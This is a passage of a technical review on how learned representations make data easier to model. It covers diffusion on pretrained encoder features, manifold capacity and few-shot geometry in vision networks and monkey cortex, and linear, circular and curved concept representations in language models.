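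*Latent diffusion* trains the diffusion model on the codes of a VAE instead of on pixels. A widely used VAE turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into 4,096 numbers, which greatly reduces the compute needed for training. But its codes are hardly abstract. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear classifier on these codes predicts the right ImageNet category about 8% of the time, compared with 84.5% on the features of DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures.

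### Adding good features without changing the space

One way to use an encoder like DINOv2 is *representation alignment*, or REPA. Training rewards an intermediate layer of the diffusion network for matching DINOv2's features of the clean picture, patch by patch. A small extra network, discarded after training, translates between the two sets of features. The standard measure of quality is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for better models. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) lists an FID of 7.9 for REPA after 400,000 training steps. The same diffusion network without alignment had an FID of 8.3 after seven million steps.

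Razavi and colleagues kept the small network and also passed its output to the later layers. This lowered the FID to 3.25 after 400,000 steps, and they report that their model trains 25 times faster than REPA.

All three networks model the same distribution of VAE codes, so good features can speed up training without making the data simpler. They do this by supplying knowledge about pictures that the diffusion network would otherwise have to learn. This makes any experiment that uses a pretrained encoder harder to interpret.

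### Diffusion in the space of a pretrained encoder

Zheng and colleagues went further by replacing the VAE with a *representation autoencoder* (RAE), which combines a frozen pretrained encoder, usually DINOv2, with a decoder trained to turn the encoder's features back into pixels. The diffusion model generates features, and the decoder turns them into a picture. DINOv2 represents a picture with 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 196,608 in total, exactly as many as the picture has pixel values.

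The usual training recipe failed at first. A large network had an FID of 23.1 on DINOv2 features, compared with 7.1 on VAE codes. They identified three problems:

- *Width.* The noise spreads over all 768 directions of each patch, and a narrower network cannot reproduce it. Even when learning a single picture, a network of width 384 must leave an average squared error of at least 1/2 per coordinate, where the noise has variance 1. Making the network deeper did not help.
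- *Noise level.* The same amount of noise per coordinate hides less of a picture when there are more coordinates. Shifting the training towards higher noise lowered the FID of the large network from 23.1 to 4.8.
- *Decoder.* The decoder had seen only the features of real pictures, while a diffusion model generates slightly imperfect ones. Adding noise to the features during decoder training brought the FID down to 4.3.

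With these changes, the model trained 47 times faster than a diffusion network of the same size on VAE codes, and 16 times faster than one with REPA. A wide output module lowered its FID further, to 2.2 after 80 passes through ImageNet.

Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison for pictures generated from written descriptions. They trained identical systems, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a 2.4-billion-parameter diffusion model, on features from the encoder SigLIP-2 and on the codes of a leading VAE. Training on the features was 4.0 times faster on GenEval and 4.6 times faster on DPG-Bench, two tests of whether pictures match their descriptions.

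SigLIP-2 was trained on captioned images, which could give it an advantage on such tests. An encoder trained without text scored 46.0 on GenEval, compared with 49.5 for SigLIP-2 and 39.6 for the VAE. So captions may account for part of SigLIP-2's lead over the VAE, but probably not most of it.

### What makes a space easy to model

To check whether having many coordinates might help by itself, Zheng and colleagues trained the same networks on pixels and on DINOv2 features, with 768 numbers per patch in both cases. After 80 passes through the training data, the FID (lower is better) was 51.1 on pixels and 4.3 on DINOv2 features. Since the number of coordinates was the same, it cannot explain the difference, and they concluded that the structure of the representation is crucial.

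This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) argue that velocity is a poor target for a network working on pixels. Clean pictures lie near a low-dimensional manifold, but noise fills the whole space, and so does the velocity, which contains the noise. A network of limited width can filter out noise more easily than it can reproduce it. When they placed two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space, a network with 256 units per layer succeeded only if it predicted the clean data. On ImageNet pixels, switching the prediction from velocity to the clean picture lowered the FID from 96.5 to 8.6. Their largest model reached 1.82 without any pretrained encoder. The best RAE result was 1.13, so the representation still had an advantage, but a much smaller one.

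Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, trained diffusion models on the features of 27 encoders. Encoders whose features allowed a more accurate linear readout of ImageNet categories tended to produce better pictures, with a strong correlation of 0.81. This is some of the best evidence for Bengio's idea that the same representation makes both labels and the data's distribution easier to learn. With REPA, where the diffusion model's space stays the same, readout accuracy no longer predicted better pictures. Picture quality depended instead on how well the features captured the picture's spatial layout.

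The correlation leaves a lot unexplained. The encoders WebSSL-1B and DINOv2-B had nearly the same readout accuracy (84.1% and 83.9%), but after 20 passes the FIDs were 8.6 and 3.75.

*SpeeDiff* (2026) provides evidence that making codes easier to model also makes them more abstract. It lets the diffusion model's training signal change the encoder too, much as Ozair and Bengio's formula adapts the encoder to the prior. The accuracy of a linear readout of ImageNet categories rose by 9.45%. A new diffusion model trained on the resulting codes learned about as fast as the original, so the improvement was in the codes themselves.

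### Lost detail and flatness

Learned representations may be easier to model partly because they discard information. DINOv2's features lose fine detail, such as small text and textures. The decoder can fill in plausible detail, which is enough for a low FID but does not restore the original picture.

Singh and colleagues restored detail by adding up the outputs of several encoder layers instead of using only the last. Summing 23 of an encoder's 24 layers greatly improved reconstruction and kept the accuracy of a linear readout at about 85%. But it worsened the FID from about 1.5 to 3.0 for pictures generated without *guidance*, a technique that steers each generation step towards better pictures. The more detailed features were evidently harder to model, although the categories were just as easy to read from them. With guidance, summing seven layers worked best.

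Compression can still help under some conditions. *DGAE* (2025) found that diffusion models learn faster on smaller codes, and *DC-SAE* (2026) reports that training stays fast when semantic features are strongly compressed. Other research, which *SPAE* (2026) reviews, attributes the ease of modeling a space to its spectral structure rather than its meaning.

It is less clear whether these representations are flat. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, counted how many principal components capture 90% of the variance in the features of single patches:

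| Encoder | Numbers per patch | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 768 | 507 |
| MAE-B, trained to reconstruct hidden patches | 768 | 103 |
| DINOv2-L | 1,024 | 672 |
| DINOv2-L, retrained for reconstruction | 1,024 | 129 |

Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of ImageNet's dimension is 43. Features on a single flat manifold of that dimension would need at most 43 components. DINOv2-B's features need 507, so they either lie on a strongly curved manifold or form many separate flat pieces that point in different directions. Separate pieces would fit the evidence that images themselves lie in separate pieces. The wide spread also resembles hypothesis H3(b), in which plausible points expand to fill more of the space, but variance in many directions does not prove that the regions between the points are plausible too.

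*Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025) tested this more directly by repeating the old interpolation experiment with a VAE whose codes resemble the features of DINO, an encoder from the same family as DINOv2. Pictures decoded from points between neighbouring codes stayed sharp and coherent, which suggests that the space is at least locally close to convex. The decoder may have contributed to this result, as in 2012.

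### Fewer steps or fewer pictures

A model can train faster without learning from fewer examples. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of passes through ImageNet needed for an FID of 2 from 177 to 35. Counting repeats, the network processes about 45 million pictures instead of 227 million, but both models train on the same 1.28 million pictures. Measuring a saving in examples would require training on subsets of different sizes and comparing the best results in each space.

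Longer training can also close the gap. After 800 passes, Zheng and colleagues' model had an FID of 1.13, compared with 1.12 for REPA-E, which trains a VAE together with an aligned diffusion network. The representation seems to have saved computing time here without improving the final result.

The text-to-image study comes closer to showing a saving in examples because its training set contained 64 million pictures, 39.3 million mostly from the web and 24.7 million generated by another model. If each step used 2,048 pictures, as in closely related runs, 60,000 steps would use each picture about twice. A model that needed only a quarter of the steps would process about 31 million pictures, roughly half the set.

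Even so, the number of distinct pictures does not appear to have been the limiting factor. When Tong and colleagues doubled the number of web pictures, the GenEval score rose only from 25.9 to 26.3. Doubling the number of generated pictures raised it from 45.1 to 48.0, and combining the original web and generated sets gave 49.5. The slower model might therefore have done equally well with fewer pictures and more passes over them.

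The fine-tuning experiment is more informative about small data sets. Both models continued training on a fixed set of 60,000 high-quality pictures. The VAE-based model got much worse after 64 passes. Its training error had fallen almost to zero, a sign that it was memorising the pictures. The model using SigLIP-2 features scored higher throughout and declined only slightly, even after 256 passes. This suggests that a good representation can help a generative model learn from limited data, although both models had already trained on millions of other pictures.

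The total must also include the encoder's training data. DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures, about 110 times as many as ImageNet contains, and SigLIP-2 learned from a very large collection of pictures and text from the web. Tong and colleagues then trained their decoder on 73 million pictures. Li and He's pixel model learned only from ImageNet. If the only task is generating ImageNet pictures, using the representation therefore increases the total. It can reduce the total only if many tasks share the encoder, as in Baxter's calculation. DINOv2 does serve many other purposes.

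An encoder trained only on ImageNet would make the comparison fairer. Feng and colleagues found that DINOv1-B, which was trained this way, needs 502 components to capture 90% of the variance, almost as many as DINOv2-B. A wide spread of features therefore doesn't require the larger data set. But their generation experiments used other encoders, so they don't show whether DINOv1-B's features are equally easy to model.

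### Sentences as units

In December 2024, researchers at Meta described the *Large Concept Model*, a language model that predicts a learned representation of the whole next sentence instead of the next word. A frozen encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers. The model predicts the next sentence's numbers from those of the previous sentences, and a decoder turns the prediction into words.

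SONAR gives similar codes to sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. The model can therefore apply what it learns from one sentence to its paraphrases and translations, much as merging synonyms reduces the number of examples needed in the Random Hierarchy Model. But a paragraph can continue in several ways, and the average of two good continuations may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Some versions of the model therefore use diffusion to generate a single continuation. As with pictures, any data saved at this stage must be weighed against the sentences and translations needed to train the encoder.

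## Geometry of categories across the layers of vision networks and brains

A pretrained encoder can make pictures easier to generate, but this is only indirect evidence of how it arranges them. Researchers have also measured the shapes that categories form inside vision networks and brains, layer by layer. The idea behind these measurements comes from neuroscience and is older than Bengio's hypotheses about unfolding.

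### The untangling hypothesis

About a million nerve cells carry signals from each eye to the brain, so each glimpse of the world is a point in a space of a million dimensions. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, call the set of all glimpses of one object its *object manifold*. The manifolds of two faces, each seen from many angles, do not cross, but they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, so no flat plane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the brain untangles them step by step along the *ventral stream*, the chain of areas that supports object recognition. The stream runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

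They proposed measuring tangling with linear readouts. In earlier recordings from monkeys, a linear readout of about 200 IT neurons could classify objects despite changes in position and size. The same kind of readout failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. Nonlinear readouts of IT were not much better than linear ones, so little tangling remained in IT.

A brain area can untangle two faces by collapsing each manifold to a single point, so that it responds to a face the same way from every angle. It can also flatten the manifolds and keep the angles distinct. DiCarlo and Cox favoured flattening because the same neurons can then also be used to estimate pose, position and size. They cited as evidence that real IT neurons respond differently when an object moves. In Bengio's terms, collapsing gives invariance, while flattening is closer to disentangling. However, DiCarlo and Cox's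 pictures of flattened manifolds came from simulated IT neurons with suitable responses built in, and they did not know how the brain computes such responses from real images.

### Manifold capacity

The accuracy of a readout depends on which objects it has to tell apart. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, used a more general measure, *manifold capacity*. It gives each of P objects a random label, plus or minus, that applies to all pictures of that object. In a layer with a large number of units N, a linear readout can almost always separate the pluses from the minuses when P is small relative to N, and almost never when P is large, with a sharp change in between. The capacity α is the value of P/N at which the change occurs.

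An example with two units shows where the numbers come from. Suppose each object is a single point in the plane, and the readout's boundary is a line through the origin. As the line turns through a full circle, the labelling changes each time the line passes over a point. With four points in different directions, it passes over each point twice, which gives 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The line can produce half the labellings of four objects using two units, so the capacity is 4/2 = 2.

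Now suppose the four randomly scattered points are two pictures of each of two objects. A labelling of the objects again works half the time, but there are only two objects, so the capacity is 1. In general, the capacity is 2/M for objects made of M unrelated points. A layer with 4,096 units could separate 8,192 single points, but only about 164 objects with 50 unrelated points each. If a layer can separate more objects than that, the pictures of each object must lie closer together or vary in fewer directions.

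Two further measures describe this. At capacity, the position of the separating plane depends on at most one point from each manifold, called its *anchor point*. (It can also lie between points of the manifold.) When the labels or positions of the other objects change, the anchor point moves. The *manifold radius* R describes how far the anchor points spread from the centre of their manifold along each direction, relative to the distance between centres. The *manifold dimension* D is the effective number of directions over which they spread. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give a simple approximation:

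$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}.$$

The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes a trade-off between radius and dimension. Objects with a radius of 1 and 20 dimensions have the same capacity, 0.1, as objects with a radius of 0.5 and 50 dimensions.

### Capacity through the layers of image networks

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16. For one test, they chose 50 categories and used the 10% of pictures in each that AlexNet classified most confidently. Between the start and the end of AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. Putting these values into the approximation shows how much each change contributes:

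| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Categories in 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.032 | 131 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 0.076 | 309 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 | 525 |

Most of the gain comes from the lower dimension. If the radius had not changed, the capacity in the last layer would still have reached 59% of its actual value. Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison by replacing the manifolds with balls of the right dimension, and found 55%.

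In a control using an AlexNet with random weights, the capacity hardly rose, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. As a second control, they shuffled the pictures among the categories, and the geometry was then the same in every layer of the trained network. At the pixel level, the real categories had much the same geometry as the shuffled ones, and the radius measured there was close to the value of about 1.46 that the theory gives for unrelated points.

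Capacity rose only modestly through most of the early layers and then considerably near the end. Cohen and colleagues also made manifolds by shifting or shearing a single picture. For shifted pictures, the dimension already fell sharply right after the pixels, as expected from convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position. For the strongest distortions they tried, capacity rose almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer.

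A network's training data affects which manifolds it untangles. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues trained a network on movies of retinal waves, patterns of activity that sweep across a young animal's retina before its eyes open. Neighbouring frames show the same wave in slightly different places. They then gave the network ordinary photographs. Capacity increased with depth for shifted copies of a picture, but decreased for recoloured copies and stayed near its minimum for categories. When the training frames were in random order, even the gain for shifted copies mostly disappeared.

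### Intrinsic dimension and holes

Manifold dimension differs from the intrinsic dimension discussed at the start of this report because it also counts the extra directions into which a manifold bends, which can affect how easily a plane separates manifolds. Ansuini and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of pictures in the layers of trained image networks and found that it rises at first, then falls towards the output. Cohen and colleagues' manifold dimension also rises in the intermediate layers before finally dropping.

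Unfolding alone would not change the intrinsic dimension, because a smooth invertible map preserves it. If the fall is real, the later layers must merge different inputs, which is closer to folding. The rise is harder to interpret, because these networks stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of a manifold. The early layers probably enlarge variations that were too small for the estimator to detect in the pixels. Popular estimators are also unreliable when the true dimension is high, as Schulte and Rügamer showed.

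Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) counted the separate pieces and holes of each class as it passed through trained networks. Even very complicated classes usually ended up as a single piece without holes. Networks with max(0, z) units achieved this in fewer layers than networks with smooth tanh units, which fits the earlier point that an invertible layer cannot separate a disc from the ring around it. Deep networks spread the change over many layers, while shallow ones made most of it near their final layers.

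### Learning a new category from a few pictures

Capacity describes how many known categories a layer can separate. Learning from less data requires something else, namely that a few examples of a new category are enough. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for the error in this case. Their learner uses a fixed representation and the simplest possible rule. It averages the m examples of each of two new categories, a and b, and assigns a test picture to the category with the nearer average. The formula uses these quantities:

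- $R_a$ and $R_b$, the typical distance of each category's points from its centre;
- S, the squared distance between the two centres, divided by $R_a^2$;
- $D_a$, the effective number of directions in which category a varies;
- $O_a$ and $O_b$, the overlaps, which measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres.

If a category varies by $r_i$ along its i-th axis, its dimension is $(\sum r_i^2)^2 / \sum r_i^4$, so equal variation in 35 directions gives 35. The main terms of the formula are

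$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{1/(D_a m) + O_b/m + O_a}},$$

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The error on test pictures of category a is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds this ratio. That is 50% for a ratio of 0, 16% for 1 and 2.3% for 2.

As an example, let both categories have the same radius, with S = 0.3, 35 dimensions, both overlaps equal to 0.002, and five examples of each. The top of the fraction is 0.3. The terms under the root are 0.0057, 0.0004 and 0.002, so the root is 0.090 and the ratio is 0.15/0.090 = 1.67. The table gives the resulting error and the effect of changing one thing at a time:

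| Case | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| One example instead of five | 0.83 | 20% |
| 12 dimensions instead of 35 | 1.09 | 14% |
| Centres further apart (S = 0.6) | 2.93 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited examples | 3.35 | 0.04% |

Moving the centres apart also doubles the overlaps, because they grow with the squared distance. With the starting values, the centres are only 0.55 radii apart, so a typical picture is further from its own centre than the two centres are from each other. The method still works because the variation is spread over 35 directions and very little lies along the line between the centres.

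If category b has a radius 10% smaller than a's, the error rises to about 7% for pictures of a and falls to about 1% for pictures of b. Sorscher and colleagues found such asymmetries in real networks. For one pair of flowers, the method recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos.

More dimensions help when learning from few examples, although they lower manifold capacity. The distance from a test picture to each example is partly random, but this randomness averages out over many dimensions. A learner with many examples can average over the examples instead. The two theories also define a category's size differently. Cohen and colleagues measure the radius per dimension, so adding dimensions makes a category bigger overall, whereas Sorscher and colleagues' formula keeps the total spread fixed.

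They tested the formula on ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet categories, using 1,000 other categories that were not in its training data. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured errors, even though it treats every category as an ellipsoid. The method told two new categories apart with 98.6% accuracy from five pictures of each, and 92.0% from one picture of each. Its accuracy was only about 50% to 65% when it used raw pixels or an untrained network.

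This is strong evidence that a new category takes few examples once a good representation exists. But the task is easy, since each test has only two possible answers, and the network had already learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs. That is 1,280 earlier photographs for each of the 1,000 new categories, compared with five new ones. Networks trained on more categories learned new ones better, as Baxter's account of shared representations suggests. SimCLR, a network trained without labels, also did well, so labels were not essential.

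Errors fell fairly steadily from layer to layer in the trained networks Sorscher and colleagues tested. In the early layers, the improvement came from a large rise in dimension and smaller overlaps. In the last few layers, it came from a sharp increase in the distance between centres, while the dimension fell again and the overlaps grew.

### Monkey and human visual cortex

The formula also predicted errors in classifying 64 kinds of artificial objects from recordings of the visual cortex of macaques viewing them. With five examples of each, the accuracy was just above chance for simulated V1 neurons, 69% for recorded V4 neurons and 84% for recorded IT neurons. On the same pictures, AlexNet reached 80% and ResNet-50 93%. The monkeys' brains and the networks also tended to confuse the same objects.

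But the networks and the monkeys reached similar accuracy with different geometry. In the networks, the dimension was highest in the layer that best matches V4, whereas in the monkeys it was lowest in V4. The monkeys made up for the lower dimension with a greater distance between centres. IT had about 12 effective dimensions per category, compared with about 35 in the network. Changing 35 to 12 in the example above nearly triples the error.

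St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found from brain scans that some parts of the visual cortex support more accurate classification than others. They attributed this to the distance between category centres, whereas in most layers of artificial networks the gain in accuracy came from higher dimension. To cover many more concepts, the published version of their study also used a network trained to predict brain activity from pictures, and applied it to about a million pairs of ImageNet categories. Those results depend on how well the network predicts brain activity.

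DiCarlo and Cox's general prediction holds up well, since categories become easier to separate along the ventral stream. But a similar rise in accuracy across a network's layers does not show that the network untangles objects in the same way as the brain, because the rise can also occur with a different geometry.

### Training in some conditions and testing in others

A representation can separate categories perfectly without having separate coordinates for the factors. Suppose there are four kinds of picture, showing a man or a dog on the left or right. Here are two ways to represent them:

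| Picture | Two factors | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Man, left | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dog, left | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Man, right | (1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Dog, right | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear readout trained on all four pictures can separate men from dogs perfectly with either code. We can instead train it on only the two left-hand pictures, by taking the difference between their vectors as its weights. With the two-factor code, the weights are (2, 0), and the readout also classifies both right-hand pictures correctly. With the other code, the weights are (1, −1, 0, 0), so the readout gives zero for both right-hand pictures and does no better than chance on them.

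Neuroscientists use this test, called *cross-condition generalisation*, to measure how abstract a representation is. Bernardi and colleagues (2020) applied it to recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Johnston and Fusi (2023) call a geometry that allows such generalisation "abstract", and note that machine learning researchers call it "disentangled". This sense of "abstract" is narrower than this report's, because it concerns how a representation arranges factors, not how far they are from the pixels. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, they found that this geometry can arise from training on several tasks. This agrees with the earlier argument that many tasks can reveal factors that a single task leaves mixed.

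A readout that passes this test does not need examples from every combination. But a code with one unit per combination can have a higher capacity, because a linear readout can then label the four pictures in all 16 possible ways. With the two-factor code, it can produce only 14 of these labellings, because it cannot separate the man on the left and the dog on the right from the other two pictures.

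A representation must also pass the test for more than one factor. If a network collapses all men to one point and all dogs to another, a readout for "man" works perfectly at every position, but no readout can recover position. A shared readout for position also requires that moving a man and moving a dog change the representation in similar directions. Cohen and colleagues found that the directions in which different objects vary became less aligned after the first layers of their networks. One would expect this from training on object recognition alone, and it does not fit the idea that deeper layers arrange all factors neatly.

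### Late layers that compress the classes

If training continues after a network has learned to classify its training pictures correctly, the variation within each class can nearly vanish in the last layer. Papyan and colleagues described this *neural collapse* in 2020. The class centres also end up at equal distances from one another. With ten classes, they form a nine-dimensional simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron.

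Capacity is as high as possible in this state because every class is a single point. But the last layer contains no information about pose, position or lighting, so the training data cannot be reconstructed from it. High capacity is therefore not evidence that a network has unfolded the data in Bengio's sense.

Compression can start well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached a linear readout to each layer of trained image networks, and noted where it first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

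| Network | Layers | Layer reaching 95%, 10 classes | Layer reaching 95%, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the *tunnel*. Within it, accuracy barely improves, while the number of directions with noticeable variation in the representation falls, in most cases to about the number of classes. Adding layers to a fully connected network only made the tunnel longer. The tunnel layers still contributed to the finished network's accuracy, which fell when the researchers reset those layers to their starting weights.

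Compression makes transfer to new classes worse. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted linear readouts to their layers for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the best layer for the new classes was the last one before the tunnel, the later layers that compress the representation. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and their accuracy on new classes began to drop at a deeper layer.

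Chou and colleagues found a similar limit by varying how much the hidden layers changed during training. Moving from lazy training towards feature learning improved transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 at first, but very strong feature learning drastically reduced accuracy on the new classes, even though the network still did well on CIFAR-10. In one network, the new classes became more spread out relative to the distance between their centres, while in another they varied in more directions. Feature learning can therefore reduce the data needed for later tasks, but too much of it on a narrow task can remove that benefit.

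In large modern models, the loss in the last layers is much smaller. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 vision models on 18 image data sets, with readouts at eight points inside every layer. The best point was most often in the final layer, though usually not at its output. For four models of equal size, using the best point for each data set instead of the usual final-layer output raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

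The gains were largest for pictures on which the models did badly, such as quick drawings. As pictures became more corrupted, the best layer moved earlier. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) likewise attributes the weakness of the final layers to differences between the training pictures and the new ones. So how much depth helps depends partly on how similar the new task is to the old ones.

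### Testing for causes

Later units respond to larger patches of the image, receive input that has passed through more nonlinear steps, and are closer to the labels used in training. Because all of these change along with dimension, a fall in dimension alongside a rise in accuracy does not show that the lower dimension caused the higher accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues found that dimension and accuracy rose together in the early layers of their networks, so accuracy can improve without a fall in dimension.

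It is well established that the geometry of category manifolds largely determines how well a linear readout can separate the categories. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the manifolds in a layer without changing their shape, and capacity fell. When they replaced the manifolds with balls of the same radius and dimension, capacity stayed almost the same. These tests altered copies of the representation, not the networks that produced it, so they do not explain why training leads to this geometry.

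In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave half of the pictures in CIFAR-100 random labels and trained VGG-16 until it had memorised nearly all of them. The early layers still grouped the mislabelled pictures by their true category. The late layers separated them by their random labels, and tangled up the true categories that earlier layers had begun to separate. Untangling can therefore be a sign of memorisation, and measuring it with the training labels alone doesn't show whether the network has memorised those labels or learned the true categories.

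They then reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. The network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached before it memorised the random labels. This shows that the late layer caused much of the loss in test accuracy, which comparing layers could not have proved.

Intervening in this way is harder in brains. A readout that works on recordings from IT shows that the information is accessible there, but the monkey may not use it in that form. For networks, *Capsule Lens* (2026) notes that most accounts of how training reshapes geometry are still hypotheses without enough support. A direct test of whether geometry reduces the data needed to learn a concept would compare networks with the same training data and accuracy but different geometry, and count the examples each needs to learn a new concept. Such networks may be easy to find.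 Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step, from different starting weights. The networks ended up with about the same capacity, but some had small radii and many dimensions, while others had large radii and few dimensions.

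## What the layers of large language models show

If Bengio's argument applies to language models, concepts should be easy to read from their layers, and deeper layers should represent more abstract concepts. New concepts should then take few examples to learn. Text is useful for testing this because people write about concepts much more abstract than a man on a beach.

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. For each token of the text so far, it keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Each layer adds two updates to this list:

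$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l.$$

The update $a_l$ comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other tokens. The update $m_l$ comes from a small network with one hidden layer, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, a linear readout gives a score to every possible next token.

### Concepts as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that a model represents each concept as a direction in this space. A token's vector is then approximately a weighted sum,

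$$h \approx \sum_i s_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for concept i and $s_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The theory of recovering factors up to a linear map gives some reason to expect this from models trained to predict words.

Researchers test the hypothesis by reading and writing concepts. To read a concept, they fit a linear readout on some texts and check it on others. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, list studies that used this method to recover parts of speech, sentence structure, colours and the locations of landmarks. But *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) cautions that an accurate readout does not necessarily mean that the model encodes the structure. Researchers therefore also write concepts, by adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the vector and checking whether the model's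 output changes accordingly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) worked out how the two tests relate mathematically. In Llama 2, they found directions for most of the concepts they tried, such as the change from "king" to "queen" or from English to French.

A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called *superposition*. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so reading one concept picks up about 1.6% of another. If 20 other concepts are active at equal strength, these random errors add up to about 7% of the signal, and with 1,000 they reach 49%. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

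### Circles and curves

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle suits questions such as "What day is two days after Saturday?", because adding two days always means moving two sevenths of a turn. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, two days after Saturday would be past the end. When Engels and colleagues moved the representation around the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers changed, so the models seem to use it.

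A linear readout of the circle can extract some concepts but not others. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so it can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

The circle contradicts only part of the hypothesis. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of reports by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, and treats linearity as more fundamental. The circle takes up a plane instead of a line, but this plane can still be one term in the sum above, and researchers could adapt most methods for studying features to handle it.

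Curvature is a more serious problem for the idea of unfolding. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model tracks how many characters the current line of text contains and represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line of limited length, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for every count, which would use many more dimensions.

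A character count is a single number, so the model could represent it along a straight line, but training produced a curve. The average of the vectors for 10 and 50 characters therefore need not represent 30. To determine whether the next word fits, however, the model represents the space left on the line of text and the length of the word in roughly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

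### What single neurons contribute

Reading a concept as a direction may take thousands of coordinates, whereas a few are enough in a disentangled representation. Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the output. The hidden units in each layer's small network, usually called *neurons*, can't be rotated this way because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

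In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that it is mostly a misreading to think neurons mix unrelated concepts, as most researchers had for years. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers usually attributed this to superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

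Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many apparent mixtures look to him like one concept that grew during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

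The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

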